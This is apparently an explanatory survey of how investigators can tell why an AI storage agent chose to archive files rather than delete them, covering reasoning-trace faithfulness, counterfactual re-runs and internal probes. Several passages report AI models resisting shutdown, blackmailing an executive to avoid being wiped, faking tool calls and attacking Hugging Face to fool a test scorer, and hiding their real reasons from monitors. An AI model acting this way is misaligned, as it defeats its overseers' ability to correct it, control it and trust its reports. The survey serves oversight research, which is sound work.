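If the operator kept the reasoning text, the investigator can look for the first place where it mentions the retention policy as an obstacle to cutting costs. The position of that mention matters a good deal:

| First mention of the conflict | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Before the delete command | The agent noted the conflict and tried to delete anyway, so something else probably changed its course |
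| Between the error and the archive command | The agent's account is plausible, and the error may have prompted it to reconsider |
| After the archive command | The agent may have found the explanation afterwards |
| Nowhere | The text neither supports the agent's account nor rules it out |

The useful passage is one where the agent says it can't cut the cost as planned and still obey the retention policy. Searching for the word "retention" could miss that passage, because the agent might write about "files we have to keep" instead. The search could also find a passage where the agent lists the policy among its instructions without noticing any conflict.

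Such passages may be missing because the record has little reasoning in it. Only 670 (11.5%) of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the capture tool received summaries. In that case, the last row of the table reflects the limits of the record more than it reflects the agent.

### Silence about a conflict

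Even complete text can omit a conflict that the model can recognise. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on eight pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, or risk-seeking and risk-averse. Each system prompt assigned both roles in a pair, gave them equal authority and included no rule for choosing between them. The researchers asked each model directly whether it could satisfy both roles, and also gave it ordinary tasks on which the roles would conflict.

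The models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time when asked directly, but stated it in only 22% of their answers to the tasks. In another 36%, they mentioned some tension without saying that the roles were incompatible, and in the remaining 42% they gave no sign of a conflict. In 45% of the answers, they followed one role and dropped the other. Of the answers labelled as compromises, 35% still favoured one role, scoring off the midpoint of a five-point scale between the two.

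Lee and colleagues call this silent arbitration, and argue that the models' silence can't be explained by a simple inability to recognise the conflict. That seems right, but the 72% only measures what models can recognise when a question prompts them to compare the two roles. They may not have made that comparison while writing about, say, a house sale. The figure also rests on eight distinct questions, one per pair of roles, against twenty tasks per pair. A language model graded the answers, and every test was a single exchange with no tools.

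The situation also differs from the storage agent's, where the policy is supposed to limit the goal rather than carry equal weight. A clear order of priority might make the conflict easier to mention, or might make it seem too obvious to mention. We can't tell which from the study.

If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a policy, an investigator shouldn't treat that as proof that the policy was irrelevant. Suppose the storage agent's reasoning before the archive command says only "Archiving also reduces cost, so do that for batch 2". The retention policy may still have led the agent to archive rather than run another delete command. If asked afterwards whether its goal and the policy had conflicted, the agent would probably say yes whether or not the policy had affected its choice, because both are in its prompt and the question leads it to compare them.

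### Reasoning that fits either decision

A clear mention of the reason at the right moment is better evidence, but the agent might have written much the same passage before doing the opposite.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with a different kind of conflict, between what a model had learned in training and what it read in a document. Eight models (counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two) received 200 factual questions, each with a document giving a plausible wrong answer. In one setting, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user introduced the document. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one setting and rejected it in the other.

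Jeripity Venkata compared the two pieces of reasoning in each case by removing phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then using a small language model to turn the remaining text into vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It averaged 0.784 when the model's decision flipped, 0.817 when the decision stayed the same, and 0.140 for reasoning on unrelated questions. In one pair, a model was told that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. It partly accepted this in one setting and rejected it in the other, but both times its reasoning described him as a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a famous comet and also taught guitar.

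The result is a useful warning, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Two passages about the same astronomer will score as similar because they share a topic, even if one argues for a conclusion and the other against it. The phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed may also have contained the stated reason. If a model writes "I trust my own knowledge over this document", that is its explanation, and removing such wording leaves mostly background facts. The study is better evidence that models pad their reasoning with material irrelevant to the decision than that all of the reasoning is irrelevant.

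The samples are also small, with between 3 and 13 flipped pairs per model, too few to say much about most models individually. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning clearly changed when its answer did (similarity was 0.132 lower for flipped pairs). Jeripity Venkata had no access to the models' internal states, so the study compares texts with decisions and can't show what produced either. The questions were all factual, and the paper makes no claim about refusals or decisions to obey a rule.

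On obscure questions, a model was more likely to follow the document when it rated its own confidence low, and its ratings were slightly higher when it had known the answer beforehand. The second correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. That correlation is real across hundreds of answers, but it is nearly useless for judging a single answer.

The storage log allows a similar comparison within a single run. If the agent wrote "these files are under retention and nobody has approved deletion" both before it tried to delete batch 1 and before it archived batch 2, the sentence doesn't explain why it treated the batches differently. If the agent wrote it only before archiving batch 2, its account gains some support. To learn whether the sentence influenced the action, an investigator would have to remove or resample it and see whether the action changed.

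### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Applications often hide a model's reasoning text and show the user only the answer. The two can differ a lot in what they reveal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared them in twelve open-weight reasoning models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a claim that someone had stolen the answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

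| | Hint appears in answer | Hint missing from answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint appears in reasoning | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Hint missing from reasoning | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases where a model discussed a hint in its reasoning, its answer showed no sign of the hint. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In the worst cases, the model replaced the real reason with a new one in its answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a medical question noted that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported the correct option. In its answer, the model then chose the hinted option and justified it with a theory about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

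Many of the other omissions are less worrying. Among the models that omitted most, the most common pattern was a single-letter answer, which has no room for an explanation. A storage agent writing a report has room for one, so 55.4% is a poor estimate of how often agents' reports leave out their reasons. The word search is also crude. It would count "professor" as an acknowledgement even if the model had written that the professor's view was irrelevant. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear by accident, particularly in reasoning thousands of tokens long. About 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off some acknowledgements.

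How open a model seems can depend on which text the investigator has. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same twelve models, used text patterns and language-model judges to assess whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate, at 89.9%. But in the comparison of reasoning with answers, when the same model mentioned the hint in its reasoning, it left the hint out of its answer 92.5% of the time.

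The combination most relevant to the storage agent, an answer that mentions a hint the reasoning didn't, was also the rarest, occurring in only 48 of the 10,506 cases. If the agent's report cites the retention policy and its complete reasoning never does, that would be unusual by this standard, and a reason to suspect that the agent added the policy as an explanation afterwards. I would put limited weight on this, because training may lead models to leave embarrassing reasons, such as following a stolen answer key, out of their answers but include respectable ones, such as obeying a policy.

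The 11.8% of cases with no mention anywhere show that checking the reasoning has limits, and it may be becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

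OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The evasion findings therefore don't show that Astra routinely conceals its reasons, but they do mean that an investigator should give less weight to reasoning that shows nothing suspicious when it comes from Astra than when it comes from an older model. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

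### Inferring a motive after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the same question as the storage agent's case, on a far larger scale. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, with instructions to use one specified weakness in each target program. About 700 of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, an outside company that hosted data related to such tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers, which would have been an obvious motive.

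METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could compare what an agent had thought, what it had told others and what it did next.

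The order of events is evidence against stealing answers as the motive for the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal it. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. Many of them had tasks that couldn't be solved that way. Most of the board's activity in the day or so before the attack concerned ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

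The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An investigator who knew how the scorer worked but had only the action log would have struggled to see why agents with the right answers were still looking for something. Their mistaken belief explains this behaviour, and it was recorded only in their written reasoning.

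According to METR, agents joined the attack partly because they thought it would help the shared effort and partly from a general tendency to help other agents. One agent, which had coordinated much of the board's earlier work but wasn't a main coordinator of the attack, also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to hack. It seemed to lose interest after others found no connection, which fits that motive, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, and METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

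The word "seemed" is justified because the records were unreliable. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. The log is normally more trustworthy than the agent's own words, but here some agents had learned to alter it. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read that reasoning.

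The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that their judge erred in the same direction. METR spot-checked the work but expects that mistakes remain. Outside readers can check even less because OpenAI limited the published account to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, with the rest paraphrased.

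If METR's explanation is right, most agents would have submitted the answer and left Hugging Face alone had they known that the scorer checked only the answer. Someone could in principle test this, but about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and METR could not query it.

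## Re-running the decision without the policy

The storage agent's model may still be available, unlike the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If so, an investigator can do a counterfactual re-run by returning to the moment after the permission error, removing the retention policy from the prompt and seeing whether the agent still archives batch 2. The choice can also vary by chance, so the investigator has to repeat the decision many times with and without the policy and compare how often the agent switches to archiving.

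### Restoring the decision and changing one thing

The obvious approach is to delete the policy and start the whole task again. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system for tuning what agents keep in their context, argues against this because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The storage agent might carry out its owner check this time, learn that the legal department owns batch 2, and archive it for that reason. The system instead keeps everything before the decision as recorded, edits only the text the model sees at that point, and samples the next action repeatedly from both versions. The effect of the edit is the difference

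$$\Delta = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{original text}) - P(\text{switch} \mid \text{edited text})$$

For the storage agent, "switch" means that its next command affecting batch 2 archives the files instead of deleting them. A short program can read this from the tool call, so no language model has to judge it. If the model issues that command immediately, the software can record it and stop without running it. If the agent first asks for a file listing, the investigator needs a working copy of the storage system. Building one can be hard. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a text history can't recreate hidden state, undo irreversible operations or restore outside services to their earlier state.

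A copy can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool failed, and restoring it removed every mismatch. The final scores never differed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault. Nobody has measured whether such mismatches change what a language model does, but an unedited re-run is an easy precaution.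 *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes one in its scoring, subtracting the success rate after repeating the agent's original action from the success rate after a replacement action.

The edited history must also match the agent's environment. If the investigator changes "permission denied" to "deleted" but leaves batch 1 in the storage system, an agent that lists the volumes will find files it has supposedly deleted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the full effect of an event, the investigator must change the history and the environment together, or restart before the event.

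### Separating the policy from the error

The storage agent's switch has at least two plausible causes, so the investigator should vary both. That takes four versions of the decision, with the policy in the prompt or removed, and with the delete command failing or succeeding. Suppose the investigator runs each version 50 times and gets these invented counts of runs in which the agent switches:

| | Permission error | No error |
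|---|---|---|
| Policy in prompt | 41 (82%) | 12 (24%) |
| Policy removed | 38 (76%) | 3 (6%) |

For two versions with switch rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ runs each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Comparison | Added switches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the policy when there is an error | 6 points | −10 to 22 |
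| Adding the error when there is a policy | 58 points | 42 to 74 |
| Adding the policy when there is no error | 18 points | 4.5 to 31.5 |

The recorded agent had met the error, so the 6-point comparison is the most relevant to its explanation. An agent in its position would usually have archived batch 2 even without a retention policy. The recorded agent therefore cited a factor that made little measurable difference and omitted the one that made the most. The interval still includes effects of up to 22 points, and narrowing it to plus or minus 6 points would take about 350 runs per version.

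The policy does influence the agent. When the delete command succeeds, adding the policy raises the switch rate from 6% to 24%. The error can hide this influence because either cause is sometimes enough on its own, so the policy makes no difference in runs where the error would already cause a switch. If each cause alone always produced a switch, removing only one would change nothing, and an investigator who tested them separately might dismiss both.

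The counts fit this pattern. With neither cause, 94% of runs don't switch. The policy alone lowers that to 76% and the error alone to 24%. If the two act independently, the share that doesn't switch when both are present should be

$$0.94 \times \frac{0.76}{0.94} \times \frac{0.24}{0.94} \approx 0.19$$

This predicts a switch rate of 81%, compared with 82% in the table. The policy may therefore be just as influential after an error but have fewer runs left to change. Fifty runs per version are too few to confirm this, because the difference between the 18-point and 6-point effects has an interval of about −9 to 33 points.

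Causes that work only in combination create the opposite problem. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them separately assigns each full responsibility and counts the same effect twice. Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a cause's effect over every combination of the other causes. In the storage example, the policy gets (18 + 6) / 2 = 12 points and the error gets (70 + 58) / 2 = 64. Together they account for the 76 points between the lowest and highest switch rates. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it gives equal weight to runs without an error, which the recorded agent never faced, so the 6-point figure, measured with the error present, is better for judging the agent's sentence.

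### Finding causes nobody has suggested

The storage investigator starts with two possible causes, the policy and the error. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates the search for causes when there may be no candidates to start with. CHIVE came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question for detecting it, which stays fixed for the rest of the investigation. The investigating model then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about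 $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. Renaming only `max` cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only `min` cut it to about 7%. As in Shah's example, the error mostly depended on both names being present. Tested separately, the names would appear to account for about 70 and 80 points of the error rate, but renaming both lowers it by only 83.

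Some of the causes were lines in the system prompt, where a written policy would be. One model invented a file name for a tool call because a rule told it to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. CHIVE also found reasoning text that gave the wrong cause. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's fame, but moving the show from the top of the list to the end cut the number to 4 of 30.

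Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured rates more than the explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. For their dataset, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and they left out edits in between. By these rules, the permission error changed the storage agent's behaviour, and the policy didn't change it when the error was present. The policy's 18-point effect without the error would go unclassified. Setting the yes/no question in advance is also worth copying, because it stops an investigator from redefining "switch" after seeing the results.

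The researchers trained two models on these experiments to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved, including on a kind of test the training hadn't targeted. In that test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dispute, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change if the opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict did depend on the opinion and 9% of those where it didn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B still rarely answered yes, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered.

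The models seem to have learned how they tend to behave without learning to observe their own workings. A different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well and often produced confident but wrong explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits as well from the transcript alone as it did with any of three tools that read activations, which is a good reason to run the edit before looking inside the model.

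### Removing a reason from the reasoning text

An agent may also state its motive in its reasoning before it acts. Deleting the policy from the prompt doesn't show whether the agent's sentence about the policy had any effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested such sentences in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning can include lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appear to state their motive.

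The researchers collected 20 blackmail runs from each of four models. At every sentence of the reasoning, they kept the text before it and had the model write a new continuation 100 times. Models often return to an idea after losing the sentence that first expressed it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed away. They then compared the spread of outcomes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, with and without the idea:

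$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$ without the idea, $Q(a)$ is its probability with the original sentence in place, and a score of 0 means removing the idea does not change the probabilities. Sentences about self-preservation scored between about 0.001 and 0.003. For scale, a two-way choice that moves from 50% to 53% scores about 0.002. These sentences were also the easiest to remove for good, which took one to four attempts. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

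Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. Their caution is justified, because removing the sentence about survival leaves all the emails about the wipe in the prompt. The experiment tests whether writing the motive down affects the outcome, but a motive could influence the model without appearing in its reasoning.

The way an investigator removes a sentence also affects the result. When the researchers inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the reasoning, the models' behaviour changed little. Sentences with similar meanings that the models themselves generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. To test the storage agent's reasoning, an investigator should resample the passage until it no longer mentions retention, because a handwritten replacement might make the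 passage look less important than it was.

### Conflicting instructions in a shutdown test

The closest published parallel to the storage agent is research on shutdown resistance, where the agent's goal also conflicted with an instruction. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by the research group Palisade, reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish a set of maths problems. One interpretation was that the model wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested another, that the model didn't know which instruction took priority.

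The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to fetch problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, it received a warning that the next fetch would shut the machine down. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was another fetch. Each version had 1,000 runs.

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
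| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are submitted | 100% |

Many of Gemini's actions in the other 93% of runs were harmless, such as submitting early or saving its work, so those runs shouldn't all be counted as sabotage of the shutdown. In the runs where it disobeyed the advance instruction, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In this case, the experiments supported the cause that the written reasoning pointed to.

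The last row is the best evidence, because moving the shutdown to the end removes the conflict without telling the model what to prioritise. The other edits tell the model what to do, and a commenter on the post objected that a model may see shutdown as an obstacle to its goals and still give more weight to an explicit order. With the shutdown at the end, a strong wish to survive should still have caused some resistance, and the researchers saw none. They don't rule out a weaker preference. The third version both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep fetching problems, so the rise from 84% to 100% may not be entirely due to the clearer priority.

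The storage investigator can use the last row's design by keeping the retention policy in the prompt but changing the records so that batch 2 contains no retained files. The policy then no longer conflicts with the goal. If the agent still archives batch 2 just as often, the conflict wasn't the reason it did so.

Other wordings gave different results. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade's stricter instruction reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and found that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective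 than DeepMind's wording. An investigator should try several wordings of an edit before drawing a conclusion.

The explanation may not apply to other kinds of resistance either. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz whose prompts didn't stress the importance of the task. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with.

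### Asking the model what it would do

It would take less work to describe the storage agent's situation in a paragraph and ask the model to choose between A, delete, and B, archive. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined how well such an answer predicts what a model does when it uses tools. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts in which it could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful.

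In the simplest test, the model answered with one letter and then had to call one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined it. The researchers inserted each letter in turn and measured which tool the model called. It called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and 3% of the time after the other. The model may simply have been staying consistent with its answer, which was easy because it could see the answer and each tool matched one of the letters.

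The rates varied much more when the researchers put 94 of the conflicts into fuller scenarios:

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| All facts given, one-letter answer | 37.5% |
| All facts given, one-sentence answer | 47.8% |
| All facts given, tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, facts and harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, facts open but option left to infer | 25.4% |
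| Mailbox, facts left to find | 2.8% |

Asking for a tool call instead of a sentence raised the harmful rate by 26 points with the same facts. The rate in the last row is only 2.8% largely because 84% of those runs never resolved the conflict. Roughly one in six of the rest ended in harm. Short answers may still help identify the riskier conflicts, since adding the fictional context largely kept the conflicts in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.69). For the storage agent, however, the investigator should repeat the decision with the original history and tools. Runs in which the agent neither deletes nor archives batch 2 should be counted separately, because they could be mistaken for obeying the policy.

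### What the re-runs can't settle

Re-runs measure how a decision depends on the policy across many samples, but the agent's explanation is about one run. If the invented rates are exact, 82 of 100 runs with both the policy and the error switch. If each of those runs had a twin with the same random draws but no policy, 76 of the twins would switch and 24 would not. At least 6 of the 82 switches therefore depended on the policy, and at most 24 did. This puts the chance that the recorded switch depended on the policy between 7% and 29%. The same reasoning gives 71% to 93% for the error.

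An investigator with the original sampling seed could try to reconstruct how the recorded run would have gone without the policy by removing the policy and reusing the same random noise. But once the two texts differ by a word, the noise used for one token in the original may be applied to an unrelated token in the new run. Shah leaves this problem unsolved.

Deleting the policy removes the conflict, but it also shortens the prompt and removes a general signal that the data is valuable, and that signal might make any agent more careful. Replacing the policy with an irrelevant rule of the same length deals with the first problem. Keeping the policy but removing the retained files from batch 2 helps with the second.

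The edit can also remove too little. If the agent wrote about retention before it tried to delete batch 1, that text stays in the recorded history after the investigator removes the policy from the prompt. Even reasoning that never mentions the policy may carry its influence. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave parts of it to the same model without the hint. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The investigator should therefore have the model generate new reasoning after the error in every run, and check whether anything before the error also needs editing.

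None of these edits can remove a policy the model learned in training. The model in the runs labelled "policy removed" may still have learned to avoid deleting data, and this tendency could explain some of the 38 switches after an error. To test this, the investigator could add a line approving the deletion of both batches. If the agent then switched much less often, the learned tendency would be a plausible part of the explanation, but the approval might also have led the agent to treat the error as a fault to work around. The remaining option is to change the model's internal state directly, for example by steering, but the investigator must first find where the model represents the conflict.

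## Looking for a trace of the conflict inside the model

An investigator who has the exact tokens and weights can replay the storage agent's run and recover its activations. The activations aren't labeled, so before searching, the investigator has to decide what would count as evidence that the cost target and the retention policy conflicted inside the model.

### From a represented policy to a cause

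The table lists what an investigator might find, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Finding | In the storage agent | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the policy | A probe detects that deletion needs approval | Whether the policy clashed with anything, since its words are in the prompt throughout |
| Goal and policy favour incompatible actions at once | The cost target favours deleting batch 2 while the retention policy opposes it | Whether the clash affected the choice |
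| The state predicts which side will win | Readings before the command separate runs that archive from runs that delete | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| Changing the state changes the outcome | Weakening the signal makes the agent delete more often | Whether the edit changed something else too |

A representation of the policy is not enough to count as a trace of the conflict, because it would also appear in matched cases without a conflict. Even a trace of the conflict may not influence the agent's choice.

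A probe may correctly predict which side of a conflict will win without detecting the conflict itself, so its accuracy can be misleading. For example, if a model almost always ignores requests to write in capital letters, a probe that only detects such a request will be right almost every time it predicts that the model will ignore it.

### Two measures of conflict

Psychologists needed a measure of conflict long before language models existed. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) defines conflict as the activation of incompatible representations at the same time. One of its examples is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word activates the response "red", while seeing the ink activates "green".

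Botvinick and colleagues simulated such tasks in small networks where units for incompatible responses inhibit each other. They measured conflict as the network's energy, which for a single pair of units is

$$E = k\,a_1 a_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the units' activities and $k$ is a positive number that depends on how strongly they inhibit each other. With $k = 1$ and one unit each for "delete" and "archive", some invented activities give:

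| Delete | Archive | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The energy is zero unless both responses are active. It also meets the psychologist Berlyne's three requirements for conflict, which should increase with the strength and number of the competing responses and be greatest when they are equally strong. In the simulated Stroop task, energy was highest when the word named a different color from the ink.

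An investigator can't tell from output probabilities alone whether the model was strongly drawn to both options or nearly indifferent. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if "delete" and "archive" are the only options, scores of 2 and 2 give each a 50% chance, and so do scores of 12 and 12. Berlyne's measure of conflict accounted for strength by multiplying the entropy, which is highest when the options are equally likely, by the average activation.

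The simulated networks had one unit per response because their designers built them that way. A language model has no unit labelled "delete", so an investigator has to estimate the competing pulls with probes. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did this for moral judgments. They trained one probe on questions about duties and another on questions about consequences, and scored the conflict between them as

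$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

Here $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities the two probes predict, and $c$ is each probe's confidence, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at either extreme. For the storage agent, one probe could estimate whether deleting batch 2 serves the cost target and the other whether the policy allows it. If they give 0.95 and 0.10, their confidences are 0.90 and 0.80, and the conflict score is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. If the policy probe gives 0.45 instead, the score falls to 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, because that probe's confidence is much lower.

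Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in a set of high-conflict and low-conflict questions. The answers varied more when the conflict score was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. The score therefore accounts for roughly 8% to 13% of the variation, and even that may not be due to conflict. The researchers didn't control for difficulty, and harder questions could both make the probes disagree and make the answers less stable.

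Their later checks found problems with the probes. Rephrasing a question without altering its meaning often changed the predictions, so the probes were partly responding to the benchmark's wording. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or B but didn't make its moral judgments more accurate. The probes' confidence also stayed high on kinds of moral question they hadn't been trained on, even when their accuracy was near chance. This undermines the confidence term, which is meant to screen out uncertain readings.

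### Predicting which instruction will win

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied direct clashes between the system prompt and the user, which are closer to the storage agent's situation. They wrote 41 pairs of constraints that a model can't satisfy together, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. A program checked which constraint each response had followed. The researchers also swapped which constraint came from the system prompt and which from the user, and varied the wording around them, producing 114,800 prompts per model.

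All eight models followed the constraints at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed them. When the system and user instructions conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Llama was less likely to follow an instruction when it came from the system than when it appeared with the opposing instruction in a single user message. The researchers chose Llama for closer study to see whether a model that usually follows the user still has an internal signal of which instruction it will follow.

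They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the probes' accuracy on responses that followed the system and their accuracy on responses that followed the user.

| Predictor for Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.97 |
| Surface features only | 0.80 |
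| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.494 to 0.498 |

The surface features were the pair of constraints, the wording style of each instruction, and which constraint came from the system. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance, so the probe wasn't just fitting arbitrary labels. But the surface features alone accounted for 30 of the probe's 47 points above chance, and only the other 17 required looking inside the model. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.951 and 0.930, 20 and 16 points above their surface baselines.

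These margins may be too generous. The baseline adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it can't easily represent a preference for one constraint over another. Suppose one instruction is to write in English, the other is to write in Spanish, and the model always writes in English. It then follows the system instruction only when that instruction is the one for English. Every outcome can be predicted from the pair of constraints and which instruction contains which, but a baseline that weighs those facts separately will do little better than chance on that pair. An auditor should let the baseline use combinations of features.

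The probes also transferred poorly. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of constraint and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss. Even within a category, it averaged only 0.68 and 0.65. Transfer between the end of the system instruction and other positions in the prompt was near chance as well. These results suggest several specific signals rather than a general one for "the system is about to lose".

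### A readable signal that barely steers

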